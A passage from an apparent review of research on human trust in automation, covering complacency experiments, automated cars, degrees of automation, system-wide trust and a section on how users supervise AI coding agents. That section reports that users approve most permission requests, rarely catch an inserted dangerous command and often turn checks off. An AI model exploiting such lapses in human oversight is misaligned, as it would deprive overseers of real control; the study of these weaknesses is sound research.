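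Competing tasks have a much clearer effect. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave 40 people four half-hour sessions on a simple flight simulation. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while automation dealt with system faults, and they had to catch any it missed. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group was catching far fewer of the missed faults than the other group. When supervising the automation was their only task, people caught the missed faults very efficiently, and the pattern of reliability made no difference.

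*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes a very similar experiment with 24 adults. When the automation detected a fault, a red light came on and the computer corrected the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to spot the drifting gauge and press a key. In the constant condition, the automation corrected 14 of every 16 faults for half of the participants and nine of every 16 for the other half.

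Surprisingly, people supervised the less reliable automation no better than the more reliable automation. Participants whose automation alternated between the two levels did better, soon catching more than 80% of the faults it missed, although on average it was just as reliable as the constant automation. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues think that people quickly form a fixed opinion of a machine that behaves consistently and then stop questioning it.

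The set-up probably made such an opinion hard to correct. If nobody caught a fault, the gauge returned to normal after ten seconds and the green light never went out, so a participant who was looking elsewhere had no sign of having missed anything. Many people with the poor automation may therefore never have learned how poor it was, even though the experimenters had told them it was not completely reliable. Lee and See report that the same lapses occurred in a later experiment with much rarer faults, so an unrealistic number of failures does not explain them.

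People who monitor a system less also know less about its state. An operator in Zuboff's 1988 field study recalled judging a boiler by its sound and the colour of the fire, and felt uneasy once computers took over and those signs were no longer available. A control aid can also compensate for a growing problem so well that nobody notices it. If fuel leaks from one wing of an aircraft, the autopilot holds the wings level by applying more and more correction. The flight feels normal until the autopilot reaches its limit and disconnects, leaving the pilot to control a badly unbalanced aircraft.

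In another experiment in the 1992 report, automation took over one of three tasks for ten minutes at a time and occasionally performed it slightly wrong. Participants later reported noticing 50% of these errors when the automation was tracking a target, 40% when it was monitoring gauges and 25% when it was managing fuel. Only six people supervised each task, so these figures are rough and the order of the three tasks may be due to chance.

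After ten minutes of automation, participants took the task back and performed about as well as before, so the automation had not damaged their skill. Skill probably takes much longer to fade. The best evidence of loss over months comes from colonoscopy, where the software only pointed things out and the doctors still guided the camera. A control aid removes more practice, since a pilot on autopilot does not steer at all, so it is likely to cause a greater loss of skill.

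If operators notice that their skill has faded, their self-confidence should fall too, and by Lee and Moray's rule they will leave even more to the automation. Operators who don't notice may be in greater danger, because they will take over as readily as before and handle the system worse than they expect.

### Taking over a car, and cars that take over from people

Ordinary drivers may have to take back control from an automated car, sometimes in traffic. Kraus et al. (2019), in *The more you know*, found that drivers' trust in a highly automated car grew over their first encounters with it. Trust fell after the car malfunctioned and after it issued a takeover request, but recovered from both during the drive. Takeover requests lowered trust even though the car was designed to issue them when it reached its limits. In a second experiment, drivers who had more information about the system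 did not lose trust after a malfunction.

Trust may matter more for where drivers look than for how much they look. *Investigating shifts in driver attention and trust* (2025) reports that drivers with higher trust looked at displays inside the car more often and for longer, and turned to them sooner, especially to a tablet. The pattern was clearest when the car was driving itself or handing over control, and it matches what Cai and colleagues predicted for their own drivers. Drivers absorbed in the tablet may know a lot about the car's settings but little about the traffic ahead.

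*Trust and visual focus in automated vehicles* (2025) found that both beginners and more experienced drivers trusted the car more after a session with it. In critical situations, the beginners' cars wandered more from side to side, which the paper interprets as a sign that beginners relied too much on the automation. But beginners may also steer less steadily under pressure, so lane position alone cannot show that they trusted the car too much.

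Fatigue makes late takeovers even harder to interpret. People find watching for hazards in a partly automated car demanding and stressful, and they detect fewer of them as the drive goes on. A driver who reacts late after 40 minutes may be too tired to pay attention, and may never have trusted the car.

Some control aids reverse the roles, so the person does the work and the machine intervenes when needed. Examples are automatic emergency braking in cars and the automatic ground-collision avoidance system on F-16 fighters. If the F-16 system calculates that the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot has not reacted, perhaps because they have blacked out in a hard turn, it rolls the wings level, pulls up and returns control to the pilot.

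The pilot of such an aircraft has no task to hand over and nothing to supervise from minute to minute. The pilot still does all the ordinary flying, so skill should suffer little. The pilot decides beforehand whether to leave the system armed, which means trusting it to act in time and not to intervene during deliberate low flying. One needless pull-up may do more to make pilots switch it off than years without an intervention do to reassure them. Pilots also see little evidence that it works, since they could fly for a whole career without needing it. Lee and See mention a proposal to give automation the final authority in decisions too urgent for people, and the decision to pull up is a very clear example.

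### Supervising AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that can use tools to act, for example by running code or sending messages. Its user can approve each action in advance, or let the agent work and interrupt it if necessary. Only an agent that runs without approval is fully a control aid. The best public figures on which option users choose are for Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic. The figures come from Anthropic, which sells the product, but they cover far more people than any experiment in this field.

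In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving any of its actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for new users.

Anthropic suggests that experienced users have switched from checking every step to watching the work and stepping in when something needs correcting. This is plausible, but the interruption rate doesn't show how closely they watch. People who approve each action rarely need to interrupt, because they can redirect the agent by refusing an action. When they let it run, interrupting is the only way to stop it, so interruptions could rise even if people paid less attention.

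Most interruptions don't show distrust either. In 32% of cases people stepped in to supply missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% they did so because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others already had enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Anthropic's privacy rules prevented staff from reading the conversations, so Claude sorted the reasons instead, which makes the percentages approximate.

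People also let the agent work for longer. Most turns were short, with a median of about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The increase was steady, with no jump when Anthropic released better models. Growing trust could explain the increase, but so could more ambitious projects or product improvements.

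Across other companies' agents built on Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. If people checked in proportion to difficulty, they would be more involved in the complex tasks. But complex tasks have more steps, and approving hundreds of them one by one soon becomes impractical. Claude Code partly made up for this by stopping to ask a question more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it.

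People can approve an action without checking it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by August 2026, users approved 97% of requests for permission to take an action but rejected 39% of the agent's plans. General trust in the agent cannot easily explain both figures. Part of the gap must come from what users are asked to approve. Most single commands are harmless, so a careful person might well approve 97% of them, while a plan gives users something to have preferences about.

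To find out whether people were reading the requests, the company had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

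The testers were working in a test environment, not on their own code, so they had less to lose than real users and may have been less careful. Testers who clicked through requests without reading may also have reached their fiftieth request sooner, which would exaggerate the decline. But only one tester in seven caught the command, so real users would have to be several times more careful to catch even half of such commands. The experiment also resembles the gauge-monitoring studies of the 1990s, in which people busy with other work failed to catch rare errors in a routine process.

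Many users avoid approval requests. About half of those who run Claude Code from the command line have written a rule that approves some commands in advance, and 62% have at some point turned off permission checks or told the program not to ask again about commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. These choices are deliberate, unlike a reflexive click. But the requests interrupt people's work, and someone may turn them off to save time without believing that the agent is safe.

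Trust, habit and convenience probably explain different parts of these figures. Habit best explains why testers approved dangerous commands, since the agent had not improved between their first request and their fiftieth. Convenience is the most likely reason for many of the standing rules. The growth in unsupervised sessions is consistent with rising trust, because experienced users have seen more of the agent's work. However, Claude Code originally asked for approval by default, so some of the growth may come from people discovering a setting they would have preferred from the start. People who found the agent unreliable may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to ask users how much they trust the agent and then follow the same people over time. Neither set of figures includes such data.

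The data will become harder to interpret because, in August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. The program no longer asks these users to approve each action unless they choose otherwise. An unsupervised session usually meant that someone had decided to stop approving actions, but it may now mean only that they kept the default.

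## What experiments comparing the kinds of aid have found

A fair comparison of how much people trust different kinds of aid gives them the same job with different aids. Separate results for baggage alarms, drug recommendations and autopilots cannot show which kind people trust most, because the users, the tasks and the seriousness of an error all differ. Few researchers have made a fair comparison. Some asked which kind of aid people say they trust more, while others made the aid fail and measured which kind led to worse consequences when people trusted it wrongly.

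A driver might trust a blind-spot warning and automatic steering equally, even though their failures can have different consequences. If the warning fails, the driver still has mirrors and decides when to change lanes, but if the steering fails, the car may be in the next lane before the driver notices.

### Which kind people say they trust more

Pak and colleagues compared the kinds of aid most directly, in an online survey of 146 people: cadets at the US Military Academy, university students, and older adults with an average age of about 70. Participants read 16 short stories about a person using an everyday machine in consumer electronics, banking, transport or health. Half of the machines informed their users, as a blood glucose meter or a blind-spot alert does, and the other half were "decision automation", such as a pacemaker and automatic bill payment. Within each half, some machines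 worked well and others did not. After each story, participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that the main character should trust the technology.

Informing machines scored 5.1 on average and deciding machines 4.3. Pak and colleagues had predicted the opposite, citing a 2007 experiment by Rovira and colleagues. But the averages for each group show that the difference came entirely from the cadets:

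| Group | Informing machines | Deciding machines | Reliable machines | Unreliable machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 4.5 | 4.6 | 5.6 | 3.5 |
| Cadets | 5.8 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| Older adults | 5.0 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 4.9 |

Without the cadets, the averages would be about 4.7 for informing machines and 4.8 for deciding machines. The students judged a machine by how well it worked and not by its kind, while the cadets did the reverse. Older adults made neither distinction overall, but they trusted the deciding machines more in banking.

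Pak and colleagues suggest that training with combat systems, where a wrong decision can be grave, may lead cadets to distrust machines that decide. The survey did not ask about that training, so this is a guess. The cadets gave their lowest ratings, 2.7, to health machines that decided, and gave 6.2 to health machines that only informed. But they may have been responding to the danger rather than the kind of machine, since a faulty pacemaker can kill its owner, while a nurse can retake a wrong reading from a faulty blood pressure cuff. A better test would describe two versions of the same heart device, one that warns the patient and one that acts.

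Each combination of field, kind of aid and reliability also had only one story, so an oddity in a single product could look like a general effect. The paper is inconsistent about whether the pacemaker was reliable. Its list of stories puts the pacemaker among the unreliable machines, but in the sample story it works without any problems.

The survey also provides little evidence about cognitive aids. Seven of the eight machines that make decisions also act by themselves, and only the satellite navigation system leaves the action to its user, so the survey mostly compares control aids with machines that inform their users. Participants did not use any of the machines, and their judgements about whom a fictional rancher should trust may poorly predict what people do with their own equipment.

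Halvachi, Nazari Shirehjini and colleagues (2023), in *The Effects of Interaction Conflicts, Levels of Automation, and Frequency of Automation*, had people operate a simulated smart home in a web browser. One version only carried out commands. Another also offered information and suggestions, a third proposed actions and waited for approval, and the last acted without asking or telling the user. In some scenarios the house's actions conflicted with what the user wanted, for example by switching off lights the user had just switched on. Participants then filled in the twelve-statement trust checklist by Jian and colleagues.

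These conflicts reduced trust more when the house had more autonomy. However, the errors also differed in how much trouble they caused, since the owner can dismiss an unwanted suggestion with a click, while a house that acts alone leaves them in the dark. That difference is hard to remove because a control aid's errors take effect unless someone stops them. Still, the experiment suggests that when an aid does something people dislike, their trust can fall further if it acts alone than if it only makes suggestions.

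The sample size is unclear. The paper reports 324 participants, but its demographic details cover only 128, perhaps because the researchers discarded careless answers. If 128 people were split across the 16 conditions, each condition had about eight.

In 2016, Schaefer and colleagues pooled a larger body of evidence, 164 comparisons from 30 studies, but they examined what raises or lowers trust in automation generally, not how the kinds of aid compare. On average, the factors studied shifted trust by 0.48 standard deviations, or about half the typical spread between people. The average effect was 0.53 for factors to do with the automation and 0.49 for factors to do with the person. In studies that reported correlations, the gap was wider, at .41 for the automation and .16 for the person.

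Those figures compare sources of influence on trust. Improved accuracy would count as an automation-related factor whether the aid was an alarm or an autopilot. The pooled effects therefore do not show whether people trust alarms or autopilots more, or whether accuracy matters more for one than for the other.

### The claim that trust peaks at middle levels

Some writers say that trust is highest when a machine does a moderate share of the work and lower at either extreme. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* attributes this "inverted-U" to a 2000 article by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens. The review infers that doctors are more likely to rely to the right degree on software that recommends a treatment and waits for approval than on software that treats patients on its own.

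The 2000 article is a poor source for that claim. It set out the four-stage model, which Manzey and colleagues describe as a taxonomy. The model classifies machines but doesn't measure how people's trust changes from one class to the next.

The idea that people trust medium automation most may be a distorted version of an older proposal about performance. Manzey and colleagues explain that researchers had expected a medium degree of automation to offer most of its benefits while keeping people involved enough to retain their skills and their grasp of the situation. Somebody could easily mistake this for a claim about trust, but the two claims are independent. A person may perform well with an aid because they distrust it and check its work.

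An experiment would need to measure trust at three or more degrees of automation to find a peak in trust. Pak and colleagues compared only two categories. The smart-home experiment had enough levels, but its main finding, about how conflicts lower trust as autonomy grows, is not evidence of a peak. Doctors may well prefer software that asks for approval, but showing this would require separate evidence.

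### What happens when each kind of aid is wrong

Experiments on the harm caused by misplaced trust usually give everyone the same task, build some trust in the aid by having it be right, and then make it wrong. In a 2001 experiment by Sarter and Schroeder, which Manzey and colleagues describe, pilots had to deal with ice on their aircraft. Ice can build up on the wings or the tailplane, and the two call for nearly opposite responses. One aid reported where the ice was, which makes it a perceptual aid. The other also recommended a response, so it was a cognitive aid as well.

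An aid that showed pilots where ice had formed and an aid that recommended a response both helped them make more correct decisions, as long as the information was accurate. When it was wrong, pilots did worse than those with no aid, mainly because they followed the aid even though the way the aircraft felt contradicted it. The harm was greater with the aid that recommended a response. A likely reason is that pilots who are told only where the ice is still have to think through the response, and may notice while doing so that the aircraft is not behaving as it should, whereas pilots who are given a response can act before they notice.

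Rovira and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2007, with civilian students in a simulated military command task. They compared an aid that organised information with three aids that gave increasing help with the decision. Wrong advice left the students less accurate than they would have been unaided, and the loss was largest when the aid named a single best decision. If Pak and colleagues are right to cite this experiment for their prediction, the students also trusted the decision aids more than the information aid, even though errors by the decision aids hurt their accuracy more.

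Manzey and colleagues did not find this pattern in their first experiment, which used the same simulated space capsule as the experiment on how students come to accept wrong diagnoses. They divided 56 engineering students into four equal groups. The first group diagnosed and repaired faults unaided. The second had an aid that named the fault, the third had one that also listed the actions to take, and the fourth had one that also carried out those actions once the student approved. The experimenters told students that the aids were highly but not perfectly reliable, and that they should check each diagnosis.

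The aids correctly diagnosed 18 faults over two hours and then got one wrong.

| | No aid | Diagnosed | Diagnosed and advised | Diagnosed, advised and acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses while the aid worked | 91% | About 100% | About 100% | About 100% |
| Average seconds to order the right repair | Slower than with an aid | 28.3 | 28.5 | 20.9 |
| Average seconds with oxygen out of range | Longer than with an aid | 143 | 138 | 103 |
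| Students who got the last fault wrong | 1 of 14 | 6 of 14 | 7 of 14 | 5 of 14 |

With each aid, between a third and a half of the students followed the wrong diagnosis. Students using the acting aid made the fewest errors, but the differences between the aids were small enough to be chance. Each group had only 14 students, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 25 or 30 percentage points in either direction. It shows that a simple diagnosis can mislead people badly, but not that the three aids were equally misleading.

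The task may also explain why the aids had similar effects. All three gave the same wrong diagnosis, and each diagnosis in the simulation had a matching repair that students selected from a menu. A student who believed the diagnosis therefore had little left to decide, even if the aid did not list the actions. The pilots had more left to work out after learning where the ice was. A recommendation probably adds the most risk when people would otherwise have to think further before acting.

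Before the one wrong diagnosis, students with the acting aid approved its diagnoses about seven seconds sooner than students with the other aids, although the diagnoses were the same. On the most complex faults, where checking a diagnosis meant trying out a control as well as reading gauges, they also skipped more of the checks, usually reading the gauges but not trying the control. These shortcuts did not lead to more errors on the one wrong diagnosis, but they might have in an experiment with several wrong diagnoses.

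All three aids prevented more errors in routine work than they caused with their single wrong diagnosis. Unaided students got about 9% of the 18 ordinary faults wrong, and one in 14 misdiagnosed the last fault, for an average of about 1.7 errors per student. Aided students made almost no errors until the last fault, when 18 of the 42 followed the aid's wrong diagnosis, an average of about 0.4 errors each. If people always accepted 43% of wrong diagnoses, the aid would have to be wrong about one time in five (0.09 ÷ 0.43) before students did better without it. In practice the threshold might be higher, since people check more carefully once they have seen an aid fail. The calculation treats all errors as equally serious, which a designer of real life-support systems could not do.

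### The argument that more automation fails harder

Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, a talk given at NASA, compares automation to a tree. The taller it is, the harder it falls. The reasoning behind this "lumberjack" argument runs as follows:

1. The higher an aid's degree of automation, the more of the job it does.
2. While the aid works properly, performance therefore improves and the person has less to do.
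3. People use the attention they save on other things, and so know less about the state of the task the aid has taken over. They may also lose practice.
4. When the aid fails, a person has to notice the failure and do the job, which takes the knowledge and practice they have lost.
5. A failure therefore does more damage when the degree of automation is higher.
6. The damage rises most sharply once the aid starts selecting actions, because choosing an action forces people to keep track of what is going on.

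Trust matters at the third step. A person who trusted an aid as much as it deserved would still look away from it sometimes, but someone who trusted it too much would look away for longer. The argument does not depend on excess trust, though, because people can lose track of a task just because they are busy with another.

*Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020) summarises the main evidence, a meta-analysis that members of the group published in 2014. The meta-analysis covered 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. Within each experiment, the researchers ranked the aids from less to more automated. They also ranked the results, counting two as tied unless the difference was statistically significant.

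They then measured how well the two rankings agreed with a statistic called Kendall's tau. It is 1 if more automation always went with a better result, −1 if it always went with a worse one, and 0 if there was no pattern. For aids that all have different degrees of automation, it can be written as:

τ = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) ÷ √(all pairs × pairs with different results)

The experiment by Manzey and colleagues shows how tau is calculated. After using their aids, students had to control the capsule without them. Those whose aids had diagnosed or advised did about equally well, and those whose aid had acted did worse. The three aids form three pairs. The more automated aid had the worse result in two pairs, and the third pair was a tie, so tau is (0 − 2) ÷ √(3 × 2), or −0.82. Tau measures the order of the results but not how far apart they were, so a small decline and a large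 one would both give −0.82.

Averaged over the experiments that measured each outcome, the results support most of the argument:

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the aid worked | 16 | +.51 |
| Performance after the aid broke down completely | 9 | −.34 |
| Workload as people rated it | 12 | −.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −.29 |

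The benefit in routine work is the best supported of these findings. The results for workload and awareness were mixed. Two experiments found that people felt busier with more automation, and two found that their awareness improved. Li, Wickens and colleagues' experiment with a simulated robotic arm fits the argument especially well. Of the experiments in the meta-analysis, it had the largest gains in routine performance, the largest falls in workload and the strongest loss of awareness.

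The second row of the table has limited relevance to trust, because students in the last part of Manzey and colleagues' experiment knew that they no longer had an aid. If they controlled the capsule badly, they were out of practice rather than misled by a false belief about a machine. A wrong diagnosis does test misplaced trust, because it harms only people who accept it. The meta-analysis counted the resulting errors as signs of poor awareness, and the average effect on awareness was weaker and less consistent.

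The headline figure for the sixth step also rests on little evidence. After seeing the overall results, the researchers looked separately at six experiments in which some aids only analysed information and others also selected actions. The average tau for performance after a breakdown was −.90 in this group, far stronger than the −.34 for all nine experiments. But only two of the six seem to have measured that outcome, and both came from Manzey's research group.

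One of the two was the space-capsule experiment, whose results put the boundary in a different place from the argument. Students whose aid recommended actions improved at manual control about as much as students whose aid only diagnosed faults. Only the group whose aid carried out the actions failed to improve. Even that group diagnosed faults without help as well as the others did, so they had missed practice only in the part of the job the aid had done for them. In this experiment, the harm to skill appeared between a cognitive aid and a control aid. In the experiments with pilots and with the command task, the harm appeared between a perceptual aid and a cognitive aid, but those experiments measured how people responded to wrong advice.

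*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) gives some support to keeping people involved in the final decision. In one condition, a computer found and identified a target, and the pilot decided whether to release the weapon. In another, the computer did the whole job. Pilots responded faster in a monitoring task when they controlled the weapon, and both kinds of automation reduced tracking error compared with manual control.

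A 2002 experiment by Lorenz and colleagues seems to contradict the argument. It used an earlier version of the space-capsule simulation to compare an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs with one that carried out the repairs unless the operator vetoed them. According to Manzey and colleagues, people using the more automated aid coped better when it failed completely. They had apparently spent longer checking its diagnoses.

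The reason may be the aid's timing. It always waited a fixed interval before acting, so operators could not speed up a repair by approving it quickly, and they lost no time by checking the diagnosis while they waited. Manzey and colleagues' acting aid began the repair as soon as the student approved it, which rewarded quick approval, and their students did approve quickly. Two control aids with nearly the same degree of automation can therefore differ in whether they encourage careful checking or quick approval.

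Manzey and colleagues caution that the difference in time pressure and strong practice effects make the 2002 result hard to interpret. Their account of it is also hard to follow, because later in the article they cite it as agreeing with their finding that the acting aid weakened manual control. It is safer to treat the 2002 result as evidence that the timing of an aid matters than as proof that more automation prepares people better for failure.

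### The objection from the control room

Most of the experiments behind the lumberjack argument used students and simplified tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning criticised such tasks in their reply to Kaber. Following the sociologist Charles Perrow, they argued that complex technological systems differ from simple ones in kind, not just in size. If so, researchers cannot predict how a control-room crew will behave by scaling up the behaviour of a student watching a few gauges.

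In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) then tested the argument with experienced operators, who carried out realistic tasks in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant's control room. A computerised system helped crews run test procedures on the equipment that relieves excess pressure in the plant. The crews worked without its automation and with three increasing degrees of it. In some tests, a valve failed to close and the crew had to deal with it.

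Crews handled a stuck valve no worse when they had more automation, and they understood the situation better by the study's own measure. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model has "little to offer designers" of complex systems.

Wickens and colleagues rejected that conclusion on five grounds. The most serious is that the lumberjack argument predicts what happens when an aid breaks down or gives wrong information, but in this study the aid kept working while a valve in the plant stuck. They point out that a more capable aid could even have helped the crews manage the fault.

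This objection validly defends the argument's conclusion, but not every step leading to it. If more automation makes people less aware of the plant's state, it should also make them slower to notice a stuck valve. The crews' performance showed no sign of this. Either they had stayed aware of the plant's state or the working aid had made up for their lost awareness, and the study cannot distinguish the two.

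The other objections concern what the study measured and how well:

- To test awareness, it asked operators how important various readings were. An operator may know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open.
- Operators said that they felt more cut off from the process when there was more automation, as the argument predicts. Wickens and colleagues think that Jamieson and Skraaning gave these answers too little weight.
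- There were only eight crews for each order in which crews went through the conditions, which may be too few to detect a real drop in performance.
- The study did not measure routine performance, so it could not test whether routine gains come at the price of worse failures.

The small number of crews matters most, because only a large study can show that an effect is absent. The operators' own impressions are weaker evidence, since people can feel out of touch and still act in time.

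In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each point and kept to their sceptical conclusion. Wickens and colleagues do not claim that the argument has been confirmed in real control rooms either. They concede that their meta-analysis lacked studies of professionals in realistic settings, and say it is an open question whether its findings apply there. Sarter and Schroeder's study is some evidence that they do, since its participants were professional pilots and the aid itself was wrong. But a pilot responding to ice has seconds to act and few people to consult, while a control-room crew can compare readings and discuss them.

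Researchers have since argued about what should count as a failure of automation in such experiments. A nuclear crew's aid might go blank, display a wrong valve position, or work as designed while the plant does something its designers did not foresee. Only the wrong valve position directly tests whether the crew trusts the aid too much.

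## Several aids in one system: how trust spreads

Most experiments give people one aid at a time, but a modern car can warn of obstacles, recommend a route and steer within a few minutes. If its blind-spot warning starts beeping at guardrails, the driver should trust the warning less, but it is less clear whether they will, or should, also trust the steering less.

A driver with aid-specific trust, which many papers call component-specific trust, judges each aid on its own record, and so ignores the false beeps but keeps using the steering as before. A driver with system-wide trust judges the car as a whole, so the false beeps may lead them to stop using steering that works well. System-wide trust can also make a poor aid look better than it is, so a driver whose warning is excellent may depend too much on mediocre steering.

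Researchers use "system-wide trust" both for forming a single opinion of all the aids and for letting one aid's record merely influence trust in the others. A simple formula covers both:

trust in an aid = (1 − w) × trust earned by its own record + w × average for all the aids

If w is 0, the driver's trust in each aid depends only on that aid's own record, and if w is 1, the driver trusts every aid equally. Suppose that, based on their own records, the driver's trust would be 4 out of 10 for the warning and 8 for the steering, for an average of 6. With w at 0.25, the driver's trust is 4.5 for the warning and 7.5 for the steering.

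### One bad gauge among good ones

The earliest evidence suggested that people trust each aid separately. In Lee and Moray's pasteurisation plant, faults in one subsystem did not affect operators' trust in the other two, according to *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022).

Later experiments with cockpit-style gauges found the opposite. Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, had 36 people do a tracking task in a simulated drone flight while watching two gauges. The gauges had separate aids that differed in reliability, but participants seemed to form one overall estimate for both. In a 2010 article, Keller and Rice used aids that were 100%, 85% or 75% reliable, and again an unreliable aid reduced trust in a reliable one. Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016), in *What Are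 the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?*, point out that with only two gauges, the unreliable aid made up half the system.

Rice and Geels therefore used four gauges in another 2010 study, with three perfect aids for each imperfect one. They also dropped the tracking task, and their imperfect aid missed faults instead of raising false alarms. The imperfect aid still lowered trust in the perfect ones. *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Geels, Rice and colleagues, 2011) also used four gauges, with aids that were 70% or 100% reliable. Information and feedback about the aids improved people's performance, but how often they agreed with each aid still suggested largely system-wide trust. Not knowing which aid was faulty is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

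Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice (2013), in *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, increased the number of gauges to eight. One aid was 70% reliable and the other seven were perfect. False alarms and misses by the unreliable aid each made people depend less on the perfect ones, but false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance more than misses did.

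If people averaged the aids' reliability, one 70% reliable aid would lower the result to 85% in a pair but only to about 96% in a set of eight. Distrust spread even in sets of eight, so people may give a faulty aid more weight than its share of the system.

Performance can suffer when trust spreads between aids. Lopez and colleagues describe a 2011 flight simulation by Bean, Rice and Keller in which people who used system-wide trust performed worse with every aid, including the reliable ones. But Lopez and colleagues add that a designer may sometimes want distrust to spread. If a plant is safe only when all its subsystems work, an operator is right to stop using all of them after one fails.

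### Good and bad partners

In *Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids*, Ross (2008) tested whether a good aid can raise trust in a bad one. In the largest experiment, 329 people at the University of Central Florida watched two video feeds from a simulated search of an office building, looking for terrorists, bombs and unconscious civilians. Most participants had two agents, one for each feed, that reported what the video showed. Some participants believed the agents were people and others believed they were robots, but a program made all the reports. Each agent was right 75% or 95% of the time, and nobody told participants how reliable the agents were.

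After 60 trials, participants rated their trust in each agent from 1 to 9. The table compares agents that had an equally reliable partner with agents that had a better or worse one:

| Agent | Trust, equal partner | Trust, unequal partner | Agreement, equal partner | Agreement, unequal partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% reliable | 5.59 | 6.03 | 77% | 77% |
| 95% reliable | 7.07 | 6.84 | 85% | 83% |

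People could tell the agents apart, but each agent's partner also affected how people treated it. A good partner raised trust in the poor agent, but people didn't agree with the poor agent more often. A poor partner made people agree slightly less often with the good agent. Trust in the good agent also fell, but the drop was small enough to be chance.

The difference in trust between good and poor agents shrank from 1.48 points with equal partners to 0.81 with unequal ones. This gives a w of about 0.45 in the formula above, roughly midway between aid-specific trust and a single opinion of both agents. The estimate is rough because the rise in trust for the poor agent was only just significant in a one-sided test (p = .04).

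Two robots of the same type affected each other's ratings least, and the two supposed humans affected each other's most. Ross had expected the same-type robots to have the largest effect, since an error by one is good evidence about another that runs similar software. With about 33 people in each group, the observed order may be due to chance. But other evidence also suggests that making aids look different isn't enough to keep trust separate. In a 2018 experiment by Kluck and colleagues, described by Lopez and colleagues, people worked with four drones that differed in colour, size and wing shape, and one drone's errors still affected trust in the others.

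### One voice or four

Lopez and colleagues tried giving each aid its own name and voice. Eighty-two students set the lights in four rooms of a simulated smart home, either by hand or by asking a voice assistant to do it. Half the students had one assistant for the whole house, and the others had a different one for each room. All the lights worked perfectly for 12 trials. For the next 48, the living-room automation worked only 60% of the time. Students rated their trust from 0 to 100 at the end of each stage:

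| Room | One voice, before | One voice, after | Four voices, before | Four voices, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living room (became unreliable) | 47 | 21 | 45 | 24 |
| Bedroom | 45 | 68 | 46 | 42 |
| Kitchen | 46 | 65 | 45 | 43 |
| Dining room | 46 | 63 | 44 | 41 |

With four voices, trust fell clearly only in the living room. With one voice, trust in the other three rooms rose. Lopez and colleagues interpret this as system-wide trust because the ratings for those rooms changed when the living room lights failed, but system-wide trust should have lowered those ratings. The students may have valued the working rooms more by contrast, or have noticed over 48 more trials that the lights there always worked. Lopez and colleagues consider the second explanation but prefer their own. A group whose lights never failed would have helped show which explanation is right.

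The four voices also did not clearly improve calibration. Three rooms never made an error, yet students with four assistants rated their trust in them at about 42 out of 100, compared with about 65 for students with one. Keeping trust separate stopped the bad room's errors from lowering trust in the good rooms, but it didn't help students see how good those rooms were. The number of voices had no detectable effect on how often students used the automation.

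Lopez and colleagues suggest two reasons why these students and the pasteurisation operators kept their trust in each aid more separate than people watching gauges did. Busy people may have no time to judge each aid, whereas the students could work at their own pace and set the lights by hand. Experience may also help, since Lee and Moray's operators worked with the plant over several days, while most other experiments last about an hour. But workload can't be the full explanation, because distrust still spread when Rice and Geels removed the second task.

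The kind of aid may also affect how trust spreads. The pumps and lights were control aids, while the gauge aids and Ross's agents were perceptual aids. A person who automates one pump and runs another by hand has to think about them separately, but a person using alarms doesn't have to make that choice. However, the experiments differed in too many other ways to show whether the kind of aid explains their different results.

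### From a bad warning to the autopilot

Most of these studies used several aids of the same kind, so the evidence that a bad warning lowers trust in an autopilot is much weaker than the evidence that one bad gauge aid lowers trust in another.

Rice and colleagues came closer to testing this with two online surveys. In one, 120 people imagined a long drive in a rental car, and some read that the low-fuel light had come on when the tank was almost full. Participants rated their trust in the light, the cruise control, the reversing camera, the power steering and the antilock brakes. In the other survey, 94 people imagined a flight, and for some of them the oxygen masks dropped by mistake. Participants rated the masks, the autopilot, the flaps, the landing gear and the seat-back video screen. Rice and colleagues report that in both surveys distrust spread to devices that had not failed.

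The rental-car survey includes different kinds of aid, since the faulty fuel light is a perceptual aid and the cruise control is a control aid. But its main statistical test averages trust in the light with trust in the other four devices, so it cannot show how much trust in the cruise control fell. Participants also had no experience of the other devices and did not have to decide whether to use them.

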